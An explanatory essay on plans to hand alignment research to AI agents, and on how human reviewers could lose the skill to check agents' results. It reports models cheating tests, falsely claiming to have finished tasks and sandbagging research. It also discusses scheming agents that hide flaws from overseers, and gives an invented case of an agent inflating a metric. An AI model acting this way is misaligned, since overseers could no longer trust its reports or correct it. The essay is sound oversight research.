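# Loss of reviewer skill as a weak point in plans to hand alignment research to AI

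## What would human reviewers have to do if AI did the alignment research?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, and to find out whether they do. Developers build a large language model by adjusting billions of numerical settings (the model's weights) until it scores well in training, rather than by writing rules for how it answers questions. Alignment research is needed because they cannot tell from the weights how the model will behave in situations that training never covered.

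A few results show what the work looks like. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when a weak supervisor trains a stronger system, as humans may one day have to do. They let a small model label the training data for a larger one, and scored the outcome by the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

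To take invented scores, if the weak model scores 60, the strong model trained on correct labels scores 90, and the strong model trained on the weak labels scores 81, then PGR is 21/30, or 70%. Other results are closer to warnings. When Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4.7 coding tasks that had no solution, the model tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports both figures. In 2025, Johannes Gasteiger and colleagues at Anthropic reported that AI systems doing research can subtly "sandbag", or underperform on purpose.

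In automated alignment research, AI agents do a large share of the work, from running experiments to proposing ideas. An agent here is a language model that uses tools and works through a long task by itself. Several developers want their agents to do this work, and their plans leave human reviewers to decide which results to believe.

### The plan, from 2022 to now

In March 2022, Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, that researchers stop trying to solve the whole problem themselves. They should aim for a "minimal viable product", meaning an AI system aligned and capable enough to speed up the research needed to align its more capable successors. He argued that a once-and-for-all solution may be beyond what humans can find. People who can do alignment research are also scarce, and his team had more promising projects than staff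 to pursue them. Automation would let a laboratory turn computing power, and therefore money, into alignment progress. The system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, since it could work faster and try many ideas at once. It would not have to be perfectly aligned either. It could work without access to the open internet, and it could even withhold some of what it knew, as long as it was helpful often enough.

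Handing alignment research to AI depends mainly on humans being able to recognise a good alignment proposal when they see one, possibly with help from an AI system they trust. Leike defended this condition by arguing that without this ability humans would also fail to adopt good proposals from other humans, so automation makes nothing worse. That argument works if AI-written research is no harder to judge than human research of the same quality, which Bowkis and colleagues doubt. Leike worried instead that, because most empirical alignment work resembles ordinary machine-learning work, a system that can do one can probably do the other, and might speed up AI progress in general more than it speeds up alignment.

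The proposal became company policy in July 2023, when OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's aim as building a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human level and using it to solve the rest of the problem. The team gave itself four years. Leike told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that he was optimistic partly because evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research examines how far that holds. In the same interview, Leike conceded that he did not know how to align a system vastly smarter than humans, but said the problem at hand was aligning the next generation, GPT-N+1, which was much easier.

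Bowkis and colleagues turn this generation-by-generation idea into an explicit procedure, drawing on Leike, Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer, who wrote in 2025 on how humans might safely "pass the buck" to AI. They set the procedure out in order to criticise it, but theirs is the clearest statement of it:

1. Developers build a first research agent, Agent 0, and satisfy themselves that it is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective.
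2. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers on techniques for aligning the next model, Agent N+1, and collect evidence on whether those techniques succeeded.
3. The humans and agents combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment: an estimate of P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence).
4. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which joins the workforce that will assess Agent N+2.

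The agents take a larger share of the research with each round. The handover happens when they outperform humans at every relevant alignment task and take primary responsibility for the research. Proponents hope that if each model is only a little more capable than the last, the previous model will be able to align it.

The assessment in the third step has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. Of the models given a 99% chance of being safe, about 99 in 100 should be safe. Bowkis and colleagues add in a footnote that if Agent N+1 will itself do alignment research, reviewers must also estimate whether humans will be able to judge that research well enough to produce a calibrated assessment of Agent N+2. Errors also accumulate along the chain. If each assessment has a 98% chance of being right, given that all the earlier ones were, the chance that ten in a row are right is 0.98 to the tenth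 power, or about 82%.

### Tasks that are easy, hard and treacherous to check

How much reviewers would have to do depends on the kind of research they are reviewing. Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria that experts agree on. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to review. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, for example, though they would struggle to write down the rule they use. Human judgement is systematically wrong on others, which Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Their example is deciding how much an experiment on a "model organism" (a model deliberately given some flaw so that researchers can study it) reveals about whether Agent N+1 is scheming.

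A task is hard to supervise when experts agree on a wrong answer, because experts who are evenly split at least know they have a problem. Nineteenth-century physicists largely agreed that light travelled through an aether, and they gave up the idea only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues use cases like this to argue that such tasks are common in research. The history makes their claim plausible, but they give no measured error rate for alignment researchers, so how often reviewers in this field agree on something false remains unknown.

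A better reason to expect alignment to have more than its share of these tasks is that its researchers can't directly test what they want to know. A researcher trying to make a model more capable can train it, run a benchmark, change something and run the benchmark again. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a powerful model will do harm once deployed, and cannot deploy it to find out. They rely instead on stand-ins such as honesty tests, signals inside the network, and results from weaker and safer models. All the results described above are stand-ins of this kind. Even when the result is a precise number, such as a PGR of 70%, working out what it implies about humans supervising a system far more capable than themselves is a fuzzy task, and probably a hard one to supervise.

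Combining the evidence is harder still, because the pieces are not independent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers by Agent N that each suggest Agent N+1 is not scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how AI agents come to behave as they do. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the odds of scheming start out even, and each paper's result is twice as likely if Agent N+1 is honest as if it is scheming. Ten independent results would multiply the odds of honesty by 2 to the tenth power, leaving a probability of scheming of about 0.1%. Now suppose a reviewer who has read all ten papers still sees a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The probability of scheming becomes 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or roughly 5%, which is about fifty times higher. A reviewer who checks the papers one at a time will pass them all, because no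 individual paper contains a mistake.

### From research director to funding body

In the early stage of automation that Bowkis and colleagues describe, agents take on fairly open-ended tasks. They optimise a method against a metric humans have chosen (some already do this with PGR), generate test environments, and monitor other models for misbehaviour. Humans set the targets and directions and put together the safety assessment, sometimes quite informally. The assessment can include a survey of the laboratory's own research staff. Humans also make nearly all the fuzzy judgements on which the assessment depends, such as whether a result holds outside the conditions of the experiment, whether the agent has improved alignment or only the score, whether the experiments cover the situations that matter, and whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient.

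Even at this stage, some of the judgement passes to the agents without anybody deciding that it should. In automated red teaming, for example, an agent attacks a model to provoke misbehaviour. This requires judgement, even though the task looks clear-cut because an attack either works or does not. The agent chooses which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read an ambiguous transcript and what to put in the write-up. A reviewer who sees only the write-up relies on all those choices.

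Later the agents themselves propose the metrics and whole lines of research. They also increasingly write the safety assessments, which may at first look like human ones and then gradually come to use concepts that no human reader knows. Humans evaluate the agents' work, steer at a high level and allocate resources. Bowkis and colleagues compare the humans' role to that of a funding body judging the results of a grant.

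Reviewers of AI alignment research would be in a somewhat harder position than a funding body. A funding body can be wrong fairly often without doing much harm, because other scientists will try to build on a bad result and discover that it does not hold. Science has long relied on this sort of correction, and it still works tolerably well for today's AI systems. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that current models often state their bad intentions in their written reasoning, or deceive in obvious ways, and that researchers can test methods on them at low risk. With a much more capable model, an overly optimistic assessment may lead developers to deploy a misaligned system before anyone finds the error.

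### How far the laboratories have got

The published figures describe something close to the early stage. They cover AI research and development as a whole, with no separate number for alignment research, and most come from the companies themselves.

Anthropic rates its work on a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Leading, which is AL4, means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Raj also reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where the AI does at least large chunks under close human direction. None of it reached AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that an AL5 system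 would find a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution by itself. The ratings are Anthropic's own, and Claude helped produce them. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, Anthropic sampled a fifth of its work each week and had an agent based on Claude catalogue 15,000 tasks.

In November, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, published an outside check based on eleven weeks of examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and that METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI. Humans remain in control of the research and use AI largely as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous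 contributions would soon matter more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He also pointed to METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

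OpenAI reports a similar division of labour. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), the company announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and adds that such a system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), agents at OpenAI put in 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, but seldom did high-level planning. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives newer figures. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, and failed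 at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the running of a finished model. Writing code is about as crisp as research gets, so the last figure suggests that agents can fail at a task even when its crispness makes the work easy to check.

AI is already competing to some extent with humans at choosing what to do next, which might seem the task humans were most likely to keep. Anthropic compared its models with its researchers at picking the next step in a research session. According to a summary on gentic.news, the best model's choice beat the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Picking a next step is a much smaller task than choosing a research programme, and a person or a model had to judge which step was better, which is itself a fuzzy task. Still, the trend suggests that humans may give up steering the research sooner than the sketch implies.

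### The judgements that stay with humans

Human review is part of every one of these plans. Leike made it a condition of his proposal in 2022, and the Superalignment team took that proposal as its model. OpenAI still has people "judge which ideas and results to pursue" and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. At Anthropic a human supervises even the work that Claude leads. In the procedure of Bowkis and colleagues, the judgements fall to humans as follows:

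- Before Agent 0 starts work, whether it is scheming. No earlier agent can vouch for it.
- In the early stage, which questions to study and which metrics to use; whether an experiment measures what it claims to measure; whether its result holds in other settings; whether an agent has improved alignment or only the score; how far different results depend on the same assumptions; and whether the evidence as a whole justifies deploying Agent N+1.
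- In the later stage, whether a metric or line of research that an agent has invented is sound; whether a safety assessment that agents have written is calibrated; which research deserves more computing power; and, again, whether to deploy.
- At the handover, whether the agents now outperform humans at every relevant alignment task, the hard-to-supervise ones included.

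## What is the argument that reviewers will lose the skill they need?

The worry that people lose the skills they need to supervise machines is older than modern AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) described it in industrial plants, where operators who had once controlled the process by hand now mostly watched a computer do it. Engineers tended to see operators as unreliable and automated whatever they could. Operators were left with the tasks nobody knew how to automate, plus the new tasks of watching the automatic system and taking over when it failed.

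Taking over requires skills that operators can lose while monitoring. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and sets it oscillating. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice when taking over. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people best remember what they use often. They gain that knowledge by acting on the process and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first generation of monitors coped only because they were "riding on their skills" from running plants by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

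Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Also, if engineers gave a decision to the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator monitoring it has no good way to tell which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

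Bainbridge's points about vigilance and quick reactions matter less for research review, because her operators had seconds or minutes, whereas a reviewer may have days. She thought that people working without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. Her points about knowledge matter at least as much for reviewers, who are worse off than operators in one respect. A plant has target temperatures and pressures to compare the readings with, but nobody knows in advance what the right result of an experiment is.

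### The argument, premise by premise

For alignment research, the argument runs as follows:

1. AI agents take over a growing share of the work of research, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing data.
2. Reviewers judge research with skills that they acquire, and keep, by doing this work.
3. Reviewers who stop doing the work become worse at judging it, and newcomers who never do it do not become good at judging it.
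4. Over the same period, the agents' results become harder to check, and the flaws in them more costly.
5. Nothing else makes up for the loss: not automatic tests and proofs, splitting results into small claims, AI assistance for reviewers or deliberate practice.
6. Developers nevertheless rely on human reviewers to catch flawed results until the handover.

Therefore reviewers will catch a smaller share of flaws just when a missed flaw can do the most harm.

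The first five premises are empirical. The sixth describes the developers' plans, and anyone can check it by reading them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures already support the claim that agents are taking over the work. The claim that nothing else makes up for the loss is the most vulnerable, because one good enough substitute would make it false. Even if all six premises are true, the loss of skill could be too small to matter.

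The argument that people must do research to judge it well rests so far more on researchers' experience than on measurement. Feng and Liu (2026), in *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, argue that auditing an experimental pipeline for subtle bugs takes the same expertise as building one, because the reviewer has to reconstruct the author's reasoning before judging it. ("Vibe researching" is their term for research in which a human sets the direction and agents do most of the work.) Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, point to tacit knowledge, which is know-how that its holder can't fully put into words. An experienced researcher can see that a result looks too clean, or that a curve has the wrong shape, without being able to say exactly why. If they are right, a laboratory can't preserve this ability by writing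 a checklist, though the ability might survive a few years without practice.

The premise about difficulty combines two claims, that results will become more important and that they will become harder to check, and the first could be true without the second. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives reasons to expect results to become harder to check as well: automated research might use novel mathematics, and people might find it harder to notice errors introduced by AI. Companies might also employ fewer researchers, so that those who remain lose their detailed understanding of the systems and code.

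### Deskilling, never-skilling and automation bias

A reviewer may miss a flaw because they lost the skill needed to find it, never had that skill, or had it and did not use it. These causes need different remedies, but they are easy to confuse.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill that someone once had. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, says deskilling has the simplest remedy in principle, which is to bring back the practice that AI displaced. The paper also considers deskilling the most visible of the problems it discusses, because the person used to perform better. But the decline is visible only if somebody measured the person's earlier performance. A laboratory that has never tested its reviewers on flawed results would have nothing to compare their present performance with.

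Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work through which people learn it. Refresher courses can't restore a skill that someone never had, so the remedy has to change how people learn. Feng and Liu suggest that students earn the use of agents one task at a time. A student might first write one or two literature surveys unaided, or build a standard method from scratch and explain how it fails, before delegating that kind of work. Senior people can also be never-skilled. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that agents let people work outside their own field, where they may be unable to supervise what the agents do.

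Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, however skilled the person is. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of medical studies, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The experienced readers still had their skill, since they were using it on the other images in the same experiment. It gave them some protection, but more practice would not have fully solved the problem. The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary work, because the experimenters made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong and no patient's care depended on the answers.

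The remedies for automation bias therefore focus on how people review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) recommends that reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. Accountability may also help. In a 1996 experiment cited in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and deferred less. Teaching people about AI is apparently not enough. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy, yet those who received deliberately wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who didn't. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped.

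Automation bias can also lead to deskilling. According to *AI as Teammate*, each decision to defer to the machine may be reasonable, even efficient, but together these decisions take away the practice people need to maintain their skill.

To find out which problem it has, a laboratory could plant known errors in work that people have already verified, then test reviewers with and without their usual AI checker, as Gan and Gan (2026) propose in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. Reviewers who do badly without the checker lack the skill, and earlier scores would show whether they ever had it. If they do well alone but gain less from the checker than its accuracy would predict, they may be deferring to it, or it may be giving them evidence they already had. Gan and Gan also mention experts who still have their skills but have not followed the current situation. Operators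 in the plants Bainbridge described dealt with this by coming in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

### Why the loss might feed on itself

Anthropic has called its own version of the problem a "paradox of supervision", because using its model well requires skills that using the model may erode. Other recent statements of the argument also give reasons why the loss might grow instead of correcting itself.

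Feng and Liu argue that a doctoral student who spends weeks rebuilding someone else's method learns what can go wrong in the code, and one who derives a formula by hand learns where it fails. A student who delegates this work to AI from the start may publish just as much without learning either. They describe a possible vicious cycle in which AI agents reduce the need for hands-on training, researchers with weaker foundations supervise the agents less well, research quality falls, and the field relies more on agents to compensate. *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?* (2026) extends this to peer review, where researchers who can no longer spot technical errors would have to rely on reviews written by AI.

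Neither paper offers data showing that the cycle occurs, and the cycle's last step is the weakest. A laboratory that noticed its research getting worse could train its people. The cycle continues only if the laboratory doesn't notice the decline, or if training is too slow or too expensive. Agents might also improve so quickly that research gets better even as the humans lose skill. Dependence on the agents would then still grow, but without a drop in research quality that might warn the laboratory.

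An organisation might let its reviewers' skill decline simply because maintaining it is expensive. Gan and Gan model an organisation that checks work with both human experts and an automated checker. The better the checker, the fewer additional errors a given amount of human skill prevents, so the organisation spends less on maintaining that skill. In their simulation, a better checker raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3% while it works. When the checker first fails, the organisation that had the better one detects only 21.5% of errors, against 75.0% for the organisation that had the worse one. The managers in the model foresee the loss of skill and bear the full loss from every missed error, so carelessness does not explain the result. They start retraining immediately, and after ten periods the gap has narrowed to 6 percentage points.

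These results come from a model, and Gan and Gan say their evidence from medicine and aviation does not establish that the same thing happens in AI research. The result also depends on the checker being a substitute for human skill. Some tools instead make expertise more valuable, and a laboratory using them would have a reason to keep its experts in practice.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop between weak review and AI training. Developers often train models on human approval. A tired or out-of-practice reviewer is more likely to approve a confident summary that is easy to skim, so a model trained on such approvals learns to write more summaries of that kind, which makes careful review even rarer. They expect critics to reply that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns documents for the user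 to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that the user has to follow and authorise as they happen. This is a reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail. They also don't report an experiment that demonstrates the whole loop.

Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI output could overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. If so, reviewers could begin to miss flaws for lack of time while they still have the skill to find them.

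### A worked example

These invented figures show how volume, quality and skill combine. Suppose reviewers accept every sound result and catch some of the flawed ones. Early on, a laboratory produces 20 results a month, of which 20% are flawed, and reviewers catch 70% of the flawed ones. Later, its agents produce 200 results a month, of which only 10% are flawed, but reviewers now catch only 50% of the flawed ones. The middle column shows what would have happened if reviewers had kept their skill.

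| | Early | Later, skill kept | Later, skill lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results per month | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Flawed results | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Detection rate | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Flawed results accepted | 1.2 | 6 | 10 |
| All results accepted | 17.2 | 186 | 190 |
| Flawed share of accepted results | 7.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

The number of flawed results that get through rises from 1.2 a month to 10. Lost skill accounts for 4 of the 10, since 6 would have passed even if the reviewers had kept their skill. But the flawed share of accepted results falls from about 7% to about 5%, because the agents' work has improved more than the reviewers have declined. Someone who looked only at the share would correctly conclude that a randomly chosen accepted result had become more reliable, but would miss the rise in the number of flawed ones.

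The example assumes that the detection rate fell because reviewers lost skill. If the same reviewers had to handle ten times as many results, they would have a tenth of the time for each, and that alone might explain the fall. Reviewers could also make up for weaker skills by being more suspicious. In Gan and Gan's simulation, the organisation that detects only 21.5% of errors when its checker fails can detect 50.6% by letting its false-alarm rate rise from 5% to 20%. At that rate, a laboratory with 180 sound results a month would reject 36 of them, which its managers might not tolerate for long.

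Whether the share or the number of flawed results matters more for safety depends on what the developers do with the results. If they build every accepted result into the next model, the number matters, because each flawed result is another chance for something to go wrong. If a safety assessment relies on a fixed number of results, the share matters. Suppose an assessment requires ten accepted results to all be sound, and flaws occur independently. The chance that at least one is flawed is about 51% early on. Later, it is about 42% if the reviewers have lost skill and 28% if they have kept it. But assessments may well draw on more results as research expands. With forty results and skill lost, the chance is about 88%.

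Both measures treat all flaws alike, though most flaws would not change the decision to deploy a model. The developers most need to know how likely review is to miss a flaw that would change it. An average can conceal this. Over a long run in the simulation by Gan and Gan, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors and the one with the worst misses 15.0%. While their checkers are out of action, the first misses 41.3% and the second 23.0%. Gan and Gan therefore distinguish keeping average losses low from guaranteeing a minimum detection rate at all times. The guarantee matters more if an AI system might choose when to introduce an error, although they do not model such a system.

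### The flaws for which skill matters

Losing skill changes the outcome only for flaws that a practised reviewer would catch and an unpractised one would miss. In the worked example, that is 4 of the 20 flawed results a month, assuming that unpractised reviewers catch nothing that practised ones miss. Of the other 16, both kinds of reviewer catch 10 and miss 6.

Anyone would catch code that crashes or conclusions that contradict the paper's own figures. It probably takes skill to catch the errors that Gan and Gan suggest planting in tests: test data that has leaked into the training data, an inappropriate statistical test, or a reversed sign. Noticing that a result looks too clean also takes skill. Skilled and unskilled reviewers both miss errors that experts agree on, such as a mistaken theory shared by ten papers. Practice does not obviously help with those, and might make reviewers more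 confident in the theory. Gan and Gan likewise state that their framework does not protect against errors beyond human evaluation.

The proportions will change as agents improve. Agents can run their own tests and remove the simplest flaws before a human sees the work, but they may also produce more flaws that no human could find. If 9 of the 20 flawed results were beyond even a practised reviewer, and an unpractised one still caught 10, then 10 a month would get through, as in the worked example, but only one of them because of lost skill. The operator's impossible task in Bainbridge's paper is the extreme case. There, the machine makes the decisions because human judgement is inadequate, and practice can no longer close the gap.

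Reviewer skill would matter more if an agent wanted its flaws to go unnoticed. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent could hide its misbehaviour if it could predict what its overseer won't inspect. To get past practised reviewers, such an agent would have to find a flaw that even they would miss, but it could also get leaked data or a badly chosen statistical test past unpractised ones.

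The argument is therefore strongest for the period when agents do most of the research but a good human reviewer can still find many of their mistakes. Close to the handover, there may be few mistakes left that a human reviewer could find. But the decision to hand over will depend partly on results that reviewers accepted earlier, when a skilled reviewer could still have caught mistakes in them.

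## Is checking alignment research easier than doing it?

Human reviewers can keep up with agents that do most of the research only if judging a result takes less work, or less ability, than producing it. Leike believes it does, and sums this up as "evaluation is easier than generation". He claims only that alignment research is much easier to evaluate than to do, not that evaluating it is easy. If the difference is large, reviewers can lose some of their skill and still do their job.

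### Leike's case

Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers, gave sport as an example of checking being easier than doing. Spectators can see who is winning a match they could never play in. If they couldn't, nobody would know which athletes were good. People can also choose a smartphone without being able to build one. He told Filan (2023), in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, that employers can tell whether the people they hire are doing a good job, and that peer review takes far less effort than the research itself. He said peer review is not perfect but yields a lot of information quickly.

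The clearest examples of checking being easier than doing come from computer science. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. One such problem is deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. With 50 variables there are 2<sup>50</sup> possible settings, or about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup>, and a program that tried a million a second would need about 36 years to try them all. Checking one proposed setting takes a single pass through the formula.

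These problems are weak evidence about alignment research, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. For other problems, checking can be harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can tell, for every program, whether it stops. Even with the logical formula, one setting is enough to prove that the formula can be true, but nobody knows of a short proof, for formulas in general, that no setting works. Many safety claims are also negative. A researcher can show that a model has a hidden objective with one good example of the model pursuing it, but showing that it has none requires ruling out every place where one might be found.

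Leike accepts that there are exceptions to the rule that checking is easier than doing. It is easier to encrypt a message than to break the encryption, and easier to sign your name than to tell whether a scribble is your signature. He also isn't sure that anyone has a good way to work out which economic policies are good. But he argues that alignment research can't be an exception, or the field would already be in serious trouble. A researcher with a good idea couldn't convince anyone else of it, and everyone would have to arrive at it alone.

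This argument shows that researchers can recognise some good ideas, but reviewers also have to reject bad ones. Bad ideas can spread too, as when nineteenth-century physicists readily convinced one another that the aether existed.

### Wentworth's objections

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that people can safely delegate thinking they could not do themselves. In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), he compares the developers to the client in a comedy sketch who asks an expert to draw seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The client can't judge the expert's answer because he doesn't know that his request makes no sense. He may accept work with hidden problems or misunderstand sound work. He may also hire someone as clueless as himself, since it takes some expertise to recognise an expert.

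Wentworth imagines how this could happen with AI. Someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the outcome of the plan it has just proposed. A colleague examines the model's internals and finds that it is only predicting what text would usually follow such a question. The colleague correctly reports that the model is not trying to deceive anyone, and their boss decides to trust the answer. Nobody notices that the model wasn't trying to answer the question either. Wentworth expects at least 30% of the people who want to delegate alignment to AI to see through this example, and expects the real mistakes to be subtler. The example fits the raw text predictors of the time better than today's models, which developers train to answer questions.

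*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) disputes Leike's use of consumer products as evidence that checking is easier than doing. (Paul Christiano is another alignment researcher who, by Wentworth's account, thinks that checking solutions is generally easy.) Wentworth believes that if he researched almost any object in his house in depth, he would find it bad in some way that he had never noticed and would have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't notice such defects, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. So when people buy smartphones successfully, it shows only that they can judge the features they know to look at, not the phone as a whole.

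One commenter under that post replied that a product only needs to improve the buyer's life, even if a better one was possible. By that standard, people gain enormously from relying on work they could not do. The commenter is right about fridges and about much research, since a training method can be worth having even if a better one exists. But in a safety assessment, one flaw that reviewers overlooked can outweigh everything they checked and found sound.

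Another commenter divided hard-to-check results into those that leave the reviewer unsure and those the reviewer judges confidently but wrongly. An unsure reviewer can reject the result or ask for a simpler version, so the danger comes from the second kind. The commenter thought a good reviewer would rarely be confidently wrong. Wentworth's client is confidently wrong all the time, which suggests that much of the disagreement is about how good the reviewer is. Wentworth thinks it very unlikely that checking is generally easy, but he still sees a real chance that people will manage to delegate most alignment work.

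### One result, checked

The performance gap recovered (PGR), which measures how well a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor, shows what each of them gets right. In the earlier invented example, the weak model scored 60, and the strong model scored 81 with weak labels and 90 with correct ones, for a PGR of 70%. Suppose an agent reports a new training method with a PGR of 84%. The corresponding scores, in the same order, are 60, 81 and 85, and (81 − 60)/(85 − 60) does equal 84%.

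The new method did not improve the strong model, which still scores 81 when trained on weak labels. PGR rose because the agent trained the comparison model less thoroughly, so that it scored 85 instead of 90 and the gap to be recovered shrank from 30 points to 25. Once told this, a reviewer can confirm it in minutes by comparing the two reports, while inventing a method that really raised PGR might take months. Leike's principle holds here by a wide margin, as long as the reviewer thinks to check the comparison model. Wentworth's point is that someone who has never run such an experiment may not think to check it.

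The result may also have a flaw that is hard to judge even after someone points it out. In these experiments, a small model stands in for the human supervisor, and its mistakes may differ from human ones. If they are more random, the strong model may learn to ignore them, and then do much worse with the consistent mistakes that people make. A reviewer can understand this objection and still not know how much to discount the result, because the case that matters, in which humans supervise a system far more capable than themselves, is not available to test.

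Leike's own hopes have a similar limit. He expects to get research from AI this way that has no flaw reviewers could confirm if someone pointed it out. He told his audience that a core difficulty is knowing which proposals reviewers can judge like this.

### Empirical, formal and conceptual work

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), explains such differences by the tools reviewers have. They can check some alignment research with experiments and some with formal methods such as proofs. He calls the rest conceptual alignment research. Reviewers can do little to evaluate it except think about it, which he considers a comparatively weak method. The easiest tasks to evaluate are those that aim to make a number go up. Ordinary science is harder to evaluate, but Carlsmith thinks humanity has a fairly good record of judging it, and much alignment research looks to him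 like ordinary science.

His distinction depends on how people can test a piece of work, not on how abstract it is. Einstein's theory of relativity took a great deal of abstract thought, but it does not count as conceptual research because it made predictions that others could test. The PGR result contains work of every kind. The score is a number to be raised, the fairness of the comparison is a question for ordinary science, and whether a small model can stand in for a human supervisor is a largely conceptual question.

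Ordinary science still depends on reviewers asking good conceptual questions. Suppose two tests of a model's honesty give different results, and both results replicate. One test may measure whether the model says what it believes, while the other measures whether what it says is true. Further experiments could confirm this, so Carlsmith would call it empirical work. But repeating the original tests wouldn't reveal the problem, so someone has to suspect that one test is measuring the wrong thing. Leike himself has written on X that most alignment research isn't very crisp and takes research taste to evaluate.

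Carlsmith also distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. A reader who doesn't understand string theory can't tell whether a textbook on it is accurate by reading it, but can find out who wrote it and what other physicists think of them. Reviewers of human research rely on such evidence more than they may realise. They usually have good reason to think that a colleague is trying to do sound work rather than to flatter them or cheat, and it is harder to be as confident about an AI system. This weakens Leike's argument that if humans couldn't recognise good alignment proposals, they would be stuck even without AI. Humans may be able to judge proposals from people whose motives they understand, but not similar proposals from an AI.

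Reviewers who became worse at judging outputs could rely more on evidence about the process, such as how developers trained the agent or how well it performed on problems with known answers. But collecting and interpreting that evidence is itself alignment research, so someone would have to review that too.

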